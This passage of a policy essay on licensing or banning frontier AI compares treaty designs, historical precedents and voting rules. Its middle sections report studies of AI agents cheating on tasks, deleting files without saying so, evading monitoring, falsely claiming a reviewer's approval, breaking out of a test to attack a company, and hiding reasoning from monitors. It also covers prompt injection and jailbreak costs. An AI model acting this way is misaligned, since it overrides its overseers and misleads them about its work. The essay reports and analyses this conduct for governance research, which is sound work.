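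Yet the commission did not approve building any reactor between 1978 and February 2012, when it approved Vogtle. Critics of the regulator see this as a de facto ban. They point out that officials changed the requirements while plants were going up, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. Others blame the economics. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they expected and interest rates were high, and many of those cancellations came before the accident.

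Studies of construction costs suggest that regulation explains only part of the rise in the cost of American reactors. A team led from MIT reported in 2020 that "soft" costs such as supervising workers made up over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. But some of the extra supervisors were there to satisfy regulators, so regulation also contributed to the soft costs.

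Since 2012 the commission has issued combined licences, which cover both construction and operation, for 14 large reactors. The two at Vogtle started up in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion in total, about twice the original estimate. The owners of two in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and utilities shelved the other ten without building them. The utilities had permission to build those ten, but the regulations may have made them too expensive to be worth building.

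An empty tier alone is poor evidence of a ban. One has to find out whether developers stopped before applying, while waiting for a decision, after a refusal, or after getting a licence. AI developers have had plenty of money and eager customers, which American utilities lacked around 1980. So if a licensed top tier stayed empty, the licence conditions would be a likelier explanation than the cost of computers.

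### The 2025 agreement: a prohibition with exemptions

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the fullest design for an outright prohibition. It would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a limit ten times lower on further training of older models, so that companies could not keep improving those instead. Work on specialised systems, such as those for drug discovery, could continue.

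MIRI's researchers accept that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. They make an exception here because nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to give a superintelligent system goals that are safe for people. They think a licence would only determine which organisation caused the disaster. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened. They are a good reason for great caution, but they don't settle whether a ban is safer than a monopoly. That depends on whether a single developer with no competitors could recognise danger and stop in time, which supporters of MAGIC believe and MIRI doubts.

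The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could add other members later. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto decisions made by the technical body that did the daily work. That body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities its director thought safe. Some runs allowed under these exceptions could exceed the 10²⁴ limit under supervision. No applicant would have a right to an exception, so the arrangement resembles Germany's treatment of LSD.

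The rules for smaller runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, resemble a licence more closely. A developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and on-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing before it began. But inspectors from either country could withhold approval or ask for changes, and the draft sets no deadline and gives no general list of grounds for refusal. One government could therefore stop this work in the other's laboratories without amending the agreement, much as five European governments stopped crop approvals.

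If a country complained, the other side would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that failed, the dispute would go to the Executive Council, which decides by consensus and where the government that had refused would also have a seat. A company could complain only if its own government took up the case. The technical body could presume approval for some harmless kinds of training, which would help, but a deadline for inspectors and a duty to give reasons would help more.

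The halt could last decades. MIRI's researchers think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they would rather plan for a long one that leaders could end early. Some people expect AI systems to speed up safety research enough that a short pause would do, but the researchers answer that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be under reliable control, and that building stronger ones to help would create the danger the pause was meant to avoid. This worry is reasonable but weaker if researchers can do useful work with existing models, which the agreement would leave in use.

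MIRI's paper suggests conditions for ending the halt. Safety researchers would need years of success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and broad agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored project that proceeded carefully. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft agreement's articles on revision and duration do not include these relaxation conditions. The agreement would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years, and only the Executive Council could amend it. The council would not have to act even if every condition were met.

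The penalties also differ. A regulator can punish a licence holder by taking away its licence, but a worldwide ban has no licences to take away, so MIRI's draft relies on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack on the facilities. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it resumed the banned work. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the world would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the monitoring. But they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a few people could end up in control of a superintelligence.

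### Three designs compared

The table applies the six questions to the top tier under MIRI's agreement, Miotti's 2023 treaty and MAGIC. All three are proposals, so the answers describe their texts. MAGIC needs two columns.

| Question | MAGIC, for the consortium | MAGIC, for everyone else | Miotti's 2023 treaty | MIRI's 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to a licence? | Yes, under its founding treaty | No | No | No, but officials may grant exemptions |
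| Conditions achievable by known means? | For work on existing models, yes; for stronger ones, no | There are none to meet | No | No |
| Deadline for a decision? | None | None | None; yearly review of the thresholds | None; review conference every three years |
| Appeal? | None described | None | Governments only, by negotiation | Governments only, to the Executive Council |
| Anyone licensed? | One body | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, apart from any exemptions |
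| Anyone at work in the tier? | Yes | No | No, unless the agency is exempt | No new training, apart from any exemptions |

Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC's aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". That is accurate for the consortium's own staff, but for a company or university outside it, the prohibition is nearly absolute. The proposal says the largest training runs should be prohibited "by default", which suggests there could be exceptions, but it describes no way for another developer to ask for one. A company with better safety methods than the consortium could not use them in its own runs of that size. It could only give the methods to the consortium or have its researchers apply to work there.

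The consortium's stopping rule makes its own licence narrower than it looks. Until the consortium had its proof of safety, the effect would be much the same as under MIRI's agreement, with existing models in use and nobody building stronger ones.

The important difference would be how work could restart. MAGIC would already have the staff, computers and legal permission, and could resume as soon as its leaders accepted a proof. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would first have to agree to change the rules. MAGIC's arrangement is better if the main danger is that two rival governments will never agree to lift a ban that has become unnecessary. It is worse if the main danger is an institution that wants to continue and persuades itself that its proof is good enough.

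Miotti's treaty is the strictest of the three on paper because it has no exemptions. Its international agency may lift the cap only on evidence that the agency itself can build such systems safely, so a company could not end the ban by proving that its own system was safe. Even with that evidence, the agency would not have to lift the cap.

It is unclear from the text whether the agency could train models above the cap for its own research. If it could not, it would have to get its evidence from smaller systems, and the treaty would be a moratorium for everyone. If a later agreement exempted the agency, the treaty would become a monopoly much like MAGIC. MIRI's agreement could change in the same way, since one of its suggested conditions for ending the halt is a globally monitored development project. If governments started that project and kept the ban on everyone else, the project would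 have an exclusive licence.

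## Whether any developer could meet the conditions

A single threshold in a licence condition can determine whether several developers, one or none qualify for the top tier. Suppose a regulator refused a licence to any developer whose AI agents cheat too often. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an agent passes the check on a task without doing the task properly. The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

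OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's best models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's best, Gemini 4 Neon, in 8.0%. The four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 62.8%. The regulator's choice of limit would have these results:

| Highest cheating rate allowed | Developers with at least one model that passes |
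|---|---|
| 0.5% | None |
| 1% | OpenAI |
| 5% | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 10% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| 20% | The same three and at least one open-weight developer |

Moving the limit by half a percentage point would turn a de facto ban into a monopoly. A top-tier licence would cover stronger models than these existing ones, but a regulator choosing a limit today would have little other evidence to use.

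The measurements are too imprecise for limits this fine. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The model would pass a 5% limit if the regulator used the central figure, but fail if the regulator required the whole range to be below 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that a model cheats in less than 0.5% of runs would take about 600 independent runs with no cheating. Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent, so a test with only 25 scenarios could not really show this.

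The regulator would also have to decide whether to license a company or a model. Google has one model at 8.0% and another at 62.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A company that qualified with its best model might later train a worse one, so the test would have to apply to each new model.

### What a cheating rate leaves out

Different developers would qualify under a different test. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The Chinese financial site East Money reports in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. Only Google would qualify under a limit of 2.4%. If the law also set a 1%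 limit on cheating, which only OpenAI meets, nobody would qualify, even though Google meets one limit and OpenAI the other. The more conditions a law has, the more easily it can exclude everyone by accident.

Regulators might reasonably want a third condition, on how well a model's safeguards resist people seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get round the safeguards of four leading models, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no general method that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000. That is a good result compared with the other two models, but a criminal group could afford that much.

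An agent's score also depends on the instructions it receives. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more after sterner warnings. The average model would therefore meet a 10% limit only under strict instructions.

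In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published the rates at which five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a model as cheating if it left the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. An automated monitor reviewed each run and may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Under a 10% limit, both of Anthropic's models would have passed and all three of OpenAI's would have failed, the reverse of the outcome under a 1% limit on Gray Swan's results. OpenAI may have improved in the meantime, or the tasks may suit its newer models better. The institute also found that models did not always admit to cheating when asked.

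A cheating rate counts a trivial shortcut the same as a serious breach. The institute warned that more capable models could do more harm at the same rate of cheating because they may find methods that are harder to detect (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, MIRI's overview of the evidence (Rogero, 2026), also reports that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, and that models may cheat more severely when they get stuck. A regulator could weight each case by severity, but it would then have to judge every run.

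Agents that behave well alone may not do so in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

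Developers now run agents in very large groups. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, there were about 1,200 of them, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. If each agent in a group that size had a 0.8% chance of cheating, about ten would cheat on average, and others could copy them. A licence would need to require tests on groups as large as the developer planned to run.

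Finally, a model may behave differently in ordinary work than in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which programmers used coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their changes. These rates lie between Gray Swan's best and worst scores, but they cannot confirm any model's score because the study covered a mixture of models and defined misbehaviour differently.

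### Why a clean record proves so little

A regulator might prefer to look at what has actually gone wrong, but under the 3/N rule of thumb it would have to wait a very long time. The exact number N of developer-years without a catastrophe needed to rule out a yearly risk of p, with 95% confidence, is

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Yearly risk to rule out | Clean developer-years needed | Time with six licence holders |
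|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 499 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4,993 years |

Even these figures assume that the risk stays the same. If a developer trains a much stronger model every year, a clean record with the old models is only weak evidence about the new one. With a single licence holder, the waiting times would be six times as long, and during a halt no developer would accumulate any time above the line. No developer could ever qualify under a law that required a track record in the top tier before admission to it.

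A clean record can still shift opinion a little. If a regulator thinks a developer's yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, then 30 clean developer-years should raise its probability for the lower risk from 50% to about 57%, because such a record has a 74% chance of occurring under the higher risk and a 99.7% chance under the lower one. Nearly all the regulator's confidence would still come from the initial 50%, which must have rested on an argument about how the system works and what its safeguards do.

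Developers can accumulate test results much faster than years of experience. In Gray Swan's 12-day contest in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to make models misbehave, and about 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. At that scale, 30,000 trials are easy to collect, so developers can measure some failure rates very precisely. But the contest's best model still failed 0.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them against that model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. No contest can sample the event that a top-tier law is mainly about, an AI system permanently escaping human control. Researchers have to infer that risk from smaller failures, and people will disagree about how the two are related.

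### The arguments available in late 2026

Approving a top-tier system would therefore depend on arguments. The two obvious ones are that the system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe and that its developer would notice and stop it in time.

The record of real incidents gives the second argument some support. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. But no agent disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also judges that agents were far from able to set up a rogue copy of themselves that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. A developer that monitored its agents properly could have made a respectable safety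 case on this evidence.

That case is getting weaker. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Monitors rely heavily on reading that reasoning, and the institute does not think other methods can fully replace it yet. A developer that can meet a condition with this year's models may therefore be unable to meet it with next year's, even if the law stays the same.

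The argument from inability has a similar problem. METR reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Evaluators can show that a model fails at a task, but when models pass nearly all the tests, they can no longer use those tests to find the models' limits. The regulator would then have to choose between approving systems with unknown limits and refusing them all.

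OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the model's October release because it fell short of internal standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. So a demanding condition stopped one model without putting its developer out of business, and the developer had a better one ready within weeks. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged the result itself. It also applied the standard at release, when the model was already finished. A top-tier licence would have to be granted or refused before training, when nobody could run those tests.

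### Fair burden or concealed ban

Supporters of strict conditions can argue that if no developer can meet them, all should wait. On this view, a developer should have to show that the danger is under control because it chose to do something dangerous, will keep most of the profit and holds most of the evidence. The German court's rule for reactors has the same logic, since it requires the authorities to refuse a licence when engineers cannot yet provide a necessary precaution.

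Opponents reply that nobody can prove a catastrophe will not happen, and that the evidence that might come closest to proof exists only after someone has done the forbidden work. They also object on democratic grounds that legislators who knowingly pass a licensing law no one can satisfy have adopted a ban without having to defend it. Companies, they add, would spend money on applications that could not succeed.

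If no developer can meet the conditions, whether the licensed tier should stay empty depends largely on what the conditions measure. If the law requires that people can always shut a system down and no developer can show this, the tier should stay empty, because the lack of that safeguard is what makes the system dangerous. If the law instead requires a cheating rate under 0.5% and the best model scores 0.8%, the result is weak evidence that the model is dangerous, because cheating on tests is a proxy for what the regulator fears. Lawmakers should be slower to exclude every developer based on a proxy.

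Developers also need to know what would satisfy the drafters. The MAGIC plan stops the consortium when it cannot prove safety but does not define what counts as proof, so a developer facing such a condition has nothing to work towards. If drafters do not know what they would accept, it would be more honest to call the law a moratorium and set up a process for deciding that.

A condition that no company can yet meet can also lead companies to develop the technology to meet it. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by about 90% within five years, although nobody had a proven way to do it. The companies asked for an extra year, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused. After a court ordered it to reconsider, the agency granted the extension in 1973 but set interim limits strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters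 by the 1975 model year. The government postponed the full limits several more times, and manufacturers met them only in the early 1980s.

This is the best precedent for treating a hard condition as a fair burden. It worked partly because carmakers could keep selling cars and build prototypes that did not yet meet the limits. A company shut out of the top tier could still sell its older models, which would give it money and a motive to meet the conditions, but it could not build a top-tier prototype.

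### Research during a halt

How much a halt would hinder safety research depends on how much of that research needs stronger models. Much of the work on cheating in 2026 did not need them. Vaid's experiments used existing models, Zhang studied sessions programmers had already completed, and Kouremetis needed only 23 tasks and access to models. Researchers could continue all of this work under a ban on new training if they could still use existing models.

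A halt might even help, because researchers could study the same models for longer. The institute's July figures describe GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had overtaken with GPT-6.2 by November. If researchers had five years with the same models, they could follow up a result before the model went out of use. They could also find out whether a safeguard holds up over time, which nobody learns when each model lasts a few months.

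The counterargument is that safeguards have to work on the next system, which the evidence suggests will behave differently from today's. If stronger models hide their reasoning better, a monitoring method that works perfectly on today's models may fail on the first one trained after the halt. Funding is also a concern, because companies pay for much of the current research with revenue and investment from new models, and governments would have to replace some of that money.

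Researchers still seem to have years of work to do on existing models, which favors a strict halt, but the remaining uncertainty also seems to be mainly about stronger models, which counts against one. A narrow exemption modeled on the chemical weapons rules would address both by allowing a fixed amount of computing above the limit for safety experiments, if outside researchers could use it under supervision. The experiments would show whether a safety method still works on modestly more capable models. They would also be the only lawful way to train stronger models, so companies would try to get other work approved as safety research.

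### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

Someone must decide whether the conditions have been met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) gives the most detailed account of how an agreement might loosen. In its scenario, the NATO countries and China have capped the computation used to train an AI model, and some less capable countries have not joined. Meeting a relaxation condition raises the cap by a step, while a termination condition ends the agreement permanently.

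Finke looked for precedents in eight treaty regimes, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them defines a success condition that would end the treaty. They mostly deal with states that want to leave before the goal is reached. An AI agreement with real relaxation conditions would therefore be new.

The paper judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means that the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, and verifiability means that everyone can tell whether it has been met. The others are how much freedom the condition leaves to each state (sovereignty) and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully (precedent). Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear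 war in the 1960s. The grades are Finke's own judgement:

| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
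| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later body specifies the conditions | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it is also the hardest to put into words. States could appoint a council of experts to estimate the probability that unrestricted AI would cause human extinction within, say, 25 years. But governments might weigh the dangers differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and would resent being bound by its answer. Finke also considers a list of specific problems to solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. These might include proving mathematically that a system cannot produce harmful output, or fully explaining the concepts a model uses to reach its answers.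 Many developers think such proofs are out of reach.

A third possibility is to require that attackers fail to break a model's safeguards in a test. Finke cites work by Zou and colleagues, who paid testers to try to make a protected model produce harmful output on ten test cases. After a combined 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have raised its cap even though the safeguards could be broken.

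An absence of incidents is easier to check, but Finke calls it only weak evidence, because safety under the cap does not show that AI would remain safe above it. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. One database counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a requirement of zero incidents would never be met.

Since nobody can yet write good conditions for relaxing the restrictions, Finke recommends agreeing on a procedure for setting them. The restrictions on training would begin at once and last five years. During that time the member states would set up an organisation to propose conditions, which must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the states had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea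 comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states that were unsure how to protect the ozone layer committed mainly to research. Unlike Finke's agreement, the convention imposed no restrictions. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

A state could also withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up, and he bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country could catch up. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, did not allow early withdrawal and stayed in force until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would not continue.

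The weakness of Finke's five-year term is that the limits then end unless members agree to keep them. A government that expected to gain from their end could refuse every proposed condition and wait. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the members decide, which would stop a small state from doing this but not a great power. By contrast, MIRI's agreement continues until its council decides otherwise, so whoever wants to restart training must persuade the others.

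Five years is also a long time for a fixed cap. Finke accepts that a cap on computation slows AI without stopping it. If algorithms kept becoming six times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the term would match a run of about 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. At the older estimate of threefold a year, it would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Progress would probably slow if companies could not run large experiments, but even the lower figure suggests that the agreement would have loosened a great deal before anyone voted on relaxing it. The organisation would need, from the start, the power to lower the cap.

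An exclusive scheme has two limits to relax, a complication that Finke's setting mostly avoids. Governments could let the licence holder train larger models or let other developers into the tier. Better safety methods might justify the first without the second, since a method that works in one guarded laboratory may fail in fifty companies. If the law did not separate the two decisions, the licence holder could move further ahead each time its conditions were met while everyone else stayed where they were.

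### Pressure to loosen the conditions

Finke points out that companies with billions at stake will try to meet a condition whether or not they have reduced the danger it is meant to address. This is most likely with a numerical test. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but a developer could still train its models on similar tasks until they passed. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, and also sells private evaluations to AI developers. This arrangement is tolerable for a public ranking, but if a licence depended on the score, the regulator would have to run the test or pay for it.

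A known expiry date lets everyone who opposes the limits plan around it. Finke expects that developers who were confident the agreement would lapse would spend its last years preparing, for example by buying chips, which would lead to a rush when it ended. An open-ended agreement avoids the deadline, but pressure would build around each review instead.

Officials under pressure also relax rules without changing the text. A US law of 1958 forbade any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, at any dose. Laboratories then learned to detect ever smaller traces, and the Environmental Protection Agency began to overlook pesticide residues in processed food when it thought the risk negligible. In 1992 a federal court ruled that the law did not allow this. Four years later Congress replaced the rule for pesticides with a requirement of "reasonable certainty" that no harm would result. The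 agency may well have been right about the risks, but it took a lawsuit to return the decision to the legislature. An AI regulator with three impatient licence holders and a condition none of them could meet would be just as tempted to overlook small failures, and the evidence needed to sue might be confidential.

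## Who controls the licensed developer

Competition is one of the limits on what a developer's directors can do, and an exclusive licence removes it. Customers who object to the holder's conduct cannot move to an equally capable rival, and a researcher who suspects wrongdoing cannot check by building the same system. A scheme that reduces the danger from careless competition therefore increases the danger from whoever runs the remaining project.

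Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes an extreme version of this worry. Developers train a model to follow a written description of how it should behave, often called a constitution. The project's directors decide what that document says and settle the cases it doesn't cover. If the model then sped up AI research so much that the project pulled far ahead of everybody else, the directors could automate most of the economy, raise an army quickly and stop others from catching up. The project would in practice become a world government.

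Each step is uncertain. The project would have to control its AI, progress would have to be very fast, and all of this would have to happen before any government stepped in. Forethought argues only that the possibility is serious enough to affect how people design the project. A licence holder with a lead of a year or two could do less, but could still favour its host country's companies or cut off a government it disliked.

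### Decisions that need an owner

Whoever controls the license holder decides what it trains. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses an example from early satellites to show how much such decisions can matter. In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, was planning a network of medium-altitude satellites. These needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries. The US government also wanted to reach developing countries, partly to win them over from the Soviet Union, so it backed an international body that used geostationary satellites, although that technology was less mature. The directors of an AI monopoly would similarly choose between, for example, drug discovery and military planning.

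Somebody also has to decide who may use the models, at what price and for what purposes. This is separate from sharing the profits. A country could receive a generous yearly payment but no access to the best models, and access might matter more to its companies and armed forces than the money.

Dismissing the developer's leadership is a slow remedy. The board of Intelsat, the satellite organization, had to meet at least four times a year, and the assembly of its member states normally met every two years. A 90-day training run could begin and end between two board meetings. The power to shut the developer down therefore has to belong to people who can act within hours. Inspectors could stop a run, but someone would still have to appoint them and decide whether to uphold the stop.

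### Equal votes

The simplest arrangement gives each member state one vote. CERN does this and usually decides by majority, though it aims for consensus. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note, cites a data set in which about 45% of international organisations used majority voting, 35% required unanimity and 20% weighted their members' votes. Unanimity reassures states that nobody will exploit them, but it makes decisions slow. Majority voting is quicker, but powerful states are reluctant to join because the others can outvote them.

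The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted votes there in the 1990s. An AI body that gave each country an equal vote, including MAGIC if its members chose that rule, would risk losing the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Equal votes would also give people in smaller countries more voting power. Forethought estimates that about a hundred of these countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States.

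The Seabed Authority's compromise may be worth copying. Its council divides members into four chambers, including the largest investors in seabed mining and a group of developing countries. Important decisions need a two-thirds majority of the council and the support of every chamber. An AI body could have separate chambers for countries that supply chips, countries that host the computers and everyone else. Each group could block a decision that sacrificed its interests, but the body would often deadlock.

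### A worked vote

Weighted voting gives more votes to members that invest more, use more or matter more. Suppose four states own a licensed laboratory, and State A has 40% of the votes, B 25%, C 20% and D 15%. The table shows the result when each coalition votes in favour and the others vote against.

| In favour | Share | Simple majority | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 65% | Passes | Fails |
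| A and C | 60% | Passes | Fails |
| A and D | 55% | Passes | Fails |
| B and C | 45% | Fails | Fails |
| B and D | 40% | Fails | Fails |
| C and D | 35% | Fails | Fails |
| B, C and D | 60% | Passes | Fails |
| A and any two others | 75–85% | Passes | Passes |

Under a simple majority, A needs one partner, and the three smaller states together can outvote it. No state can block a decision alone. Under a two-thirds rule, A needs two partners, but nothing can pass without A, because the others have only 60% between them. Any two of the smaller states can also block a decision, since A and the remaining state have at most 65%.

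B's ten-point lead over D gives it no extra voting power, because under either rule the two can swap places in any coalition without changing the result. But if D sold just two points to A, then A and B would hold 67% and could pass anything, and C and D together could no longer block them.

The wording of the motion matters as much as the threshold. If it takes two thirds to stop a training run, A can keep it going alone. If it takes two thirds to continue, A alone or any two of the others can end it. A licence could therefore require the owners to approve each new stage of a run, so that the run stops if they disagree. A high threshold favours the largest member. At the International Monetary Fund, for example, amending the rules takes 85% of the votes, and only the United States can block an amendment alone.

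### Intelsat

Intelsat is the best-documented precedent for weighted control of a technology with both commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built a satellite network alone but preferred a partnership, which would look better to the developing countries it hoped to win over. It negotiated with a small group made up of the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they signed interim agreements in 1964, two years after Congress passed the founding law. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

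Members' votes depended on their expected use, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%. Later members could together take at most 17%, which came proportionally from the founders' shares, and the agreements guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. A 17% cut would reduce 60.1% to 49.9%, below that minimum, so the initial share was probably nearer 61%.

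The United States could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so it needed some European votes. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for certain matters, such as budgets, contracts and launches. On those matters, the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

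The Europeans accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate later, when everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. New agreements took effect in 1973. The treaty, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, based each member's share on its actual use of the satellites, but no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. The other governors split any excess equally.

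An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. Without the second option, a member with 40% of the votes would have had a veto, like state A. With it, the United States, the largest owner, needed three other governors to be sure of blocking a decision. The board had about 20 governors, so about 17 could overrule the United States. The board also appointed the director general, but an assembly in which each state had one vote had to confirm the choice. The board could dismiss the director general for cause without the assembly's approval.

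Kuwait's delegates criticized weighting by use, warning in the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) that fewer than ten countries would hold more than two thirds of the shares. The shares later spread out, though the American share was still the largest in 1996, at 19%, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

AI use would be a poor basis for votes in an AI body, because a government could buy influence by running more AI agents, whether or not it had any work for them. Forethought sees a similar problem with votes based on population. If digital minds counted as citizens, a country might create more of them to gain votes. Forethought recommends vote weights fixed in advance. These would become unfair as countries grew at different rates, so members would need to set a date to review them.

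Intelsat also had a conflict of interest. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created, both managed the satellites and represented the United States as an owner. The 1973 rules phased out its management contract over six years. In the meantime, a secretary general could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts but had no authority to supervise it. An international body that hired an AI company to train its models would depend even more on that company, because few outsiders could judge the work.

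### What carries over to AI

Intelsat's members invested capital and received returns on it, along with satellite service and free access to inventions and technical data. The treaty required Intelsat to charge every customer the same rate for the same service, so when competitors forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries benefited too. A similar rule for AI would stop the holder from charging more where customers had no alternative, but it would rule out discounts for poor countries unless the treaty allowed them.

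Governments privatised the satellite operator Intelsat in 2001, when it was already competing with regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. The amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) gave the satellites to a private company and left an intergovernmental body, with one vote per state, to supervise the company's public duties. Member states kept control over the radio frequencies and orbital positions. If the company goes bankrupt or misuses these frequencies and positions, states may authorise their use only by a firm that has signed an agreement to perform the same duties.

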